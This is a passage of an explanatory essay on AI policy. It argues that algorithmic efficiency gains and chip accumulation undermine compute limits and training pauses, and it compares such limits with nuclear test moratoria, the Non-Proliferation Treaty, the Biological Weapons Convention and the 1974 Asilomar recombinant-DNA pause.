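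Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training compute even if everyone complies. If efficiency triples each year, the authorities would have to cut the permitted size of a training run by two thirds annually to keep effective compute constant. Even during a complete pause on training, researchers could find more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies could generate training data to use when the pause ended.

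Chips can also accumulate during a pause. If all training and algorithmic research stopped for three years while a company kept serving customers and quadrupling its computing power each year, it would end the pause with 64 times as much computing power. Without the pause, its algorithms would also have become 27 times as efficient. The company would therefore be behind by a factor of 27, which it would normally make up in 16 months (log 27 / log 12 years, since computing power and algorithms together improve 12-fold a year). AGI that would have arrived in the first year without the pause could arrive as soon as the company finished its next training run. A long pause might therefore end with a faster jump in ability than would have happened without it.

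An agreed pause can end in a burst of activity, as it did with nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Lifland and colleagues worry that the collapse of an AI agreement could be dangerous in a similar way, because computing power left idle under the agreement could be put back to use. They have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage either side from breaking the agreement.

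### Nuclear treaties and research moratoria

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to control advanced chips much as the world controls nuclear material. An international agency would certify each country's AI rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Nuclear controls have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine have it. But the controls did not stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or North Korea from leaving the treaty and testing a bomb in 2006.

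Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that very few plants can make them. But the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Power stations use uranium that is too weakly enriched for a weapon, whereas the chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train the next model, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it is doing.

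Without inspections, an agreement might slow only the countries that keep to it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and secretly expanded its weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

Scientists have managed a voluntary pause at least once. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the American government issued rules in 1976. The pause covered a narrow class of experiments, mostly in universities, before any industry depended on them. AI companies, by contrast, have spending commitments, about $895 billion at Anthropic alone, that they might be unable to meet if a long pause held back their revenue.
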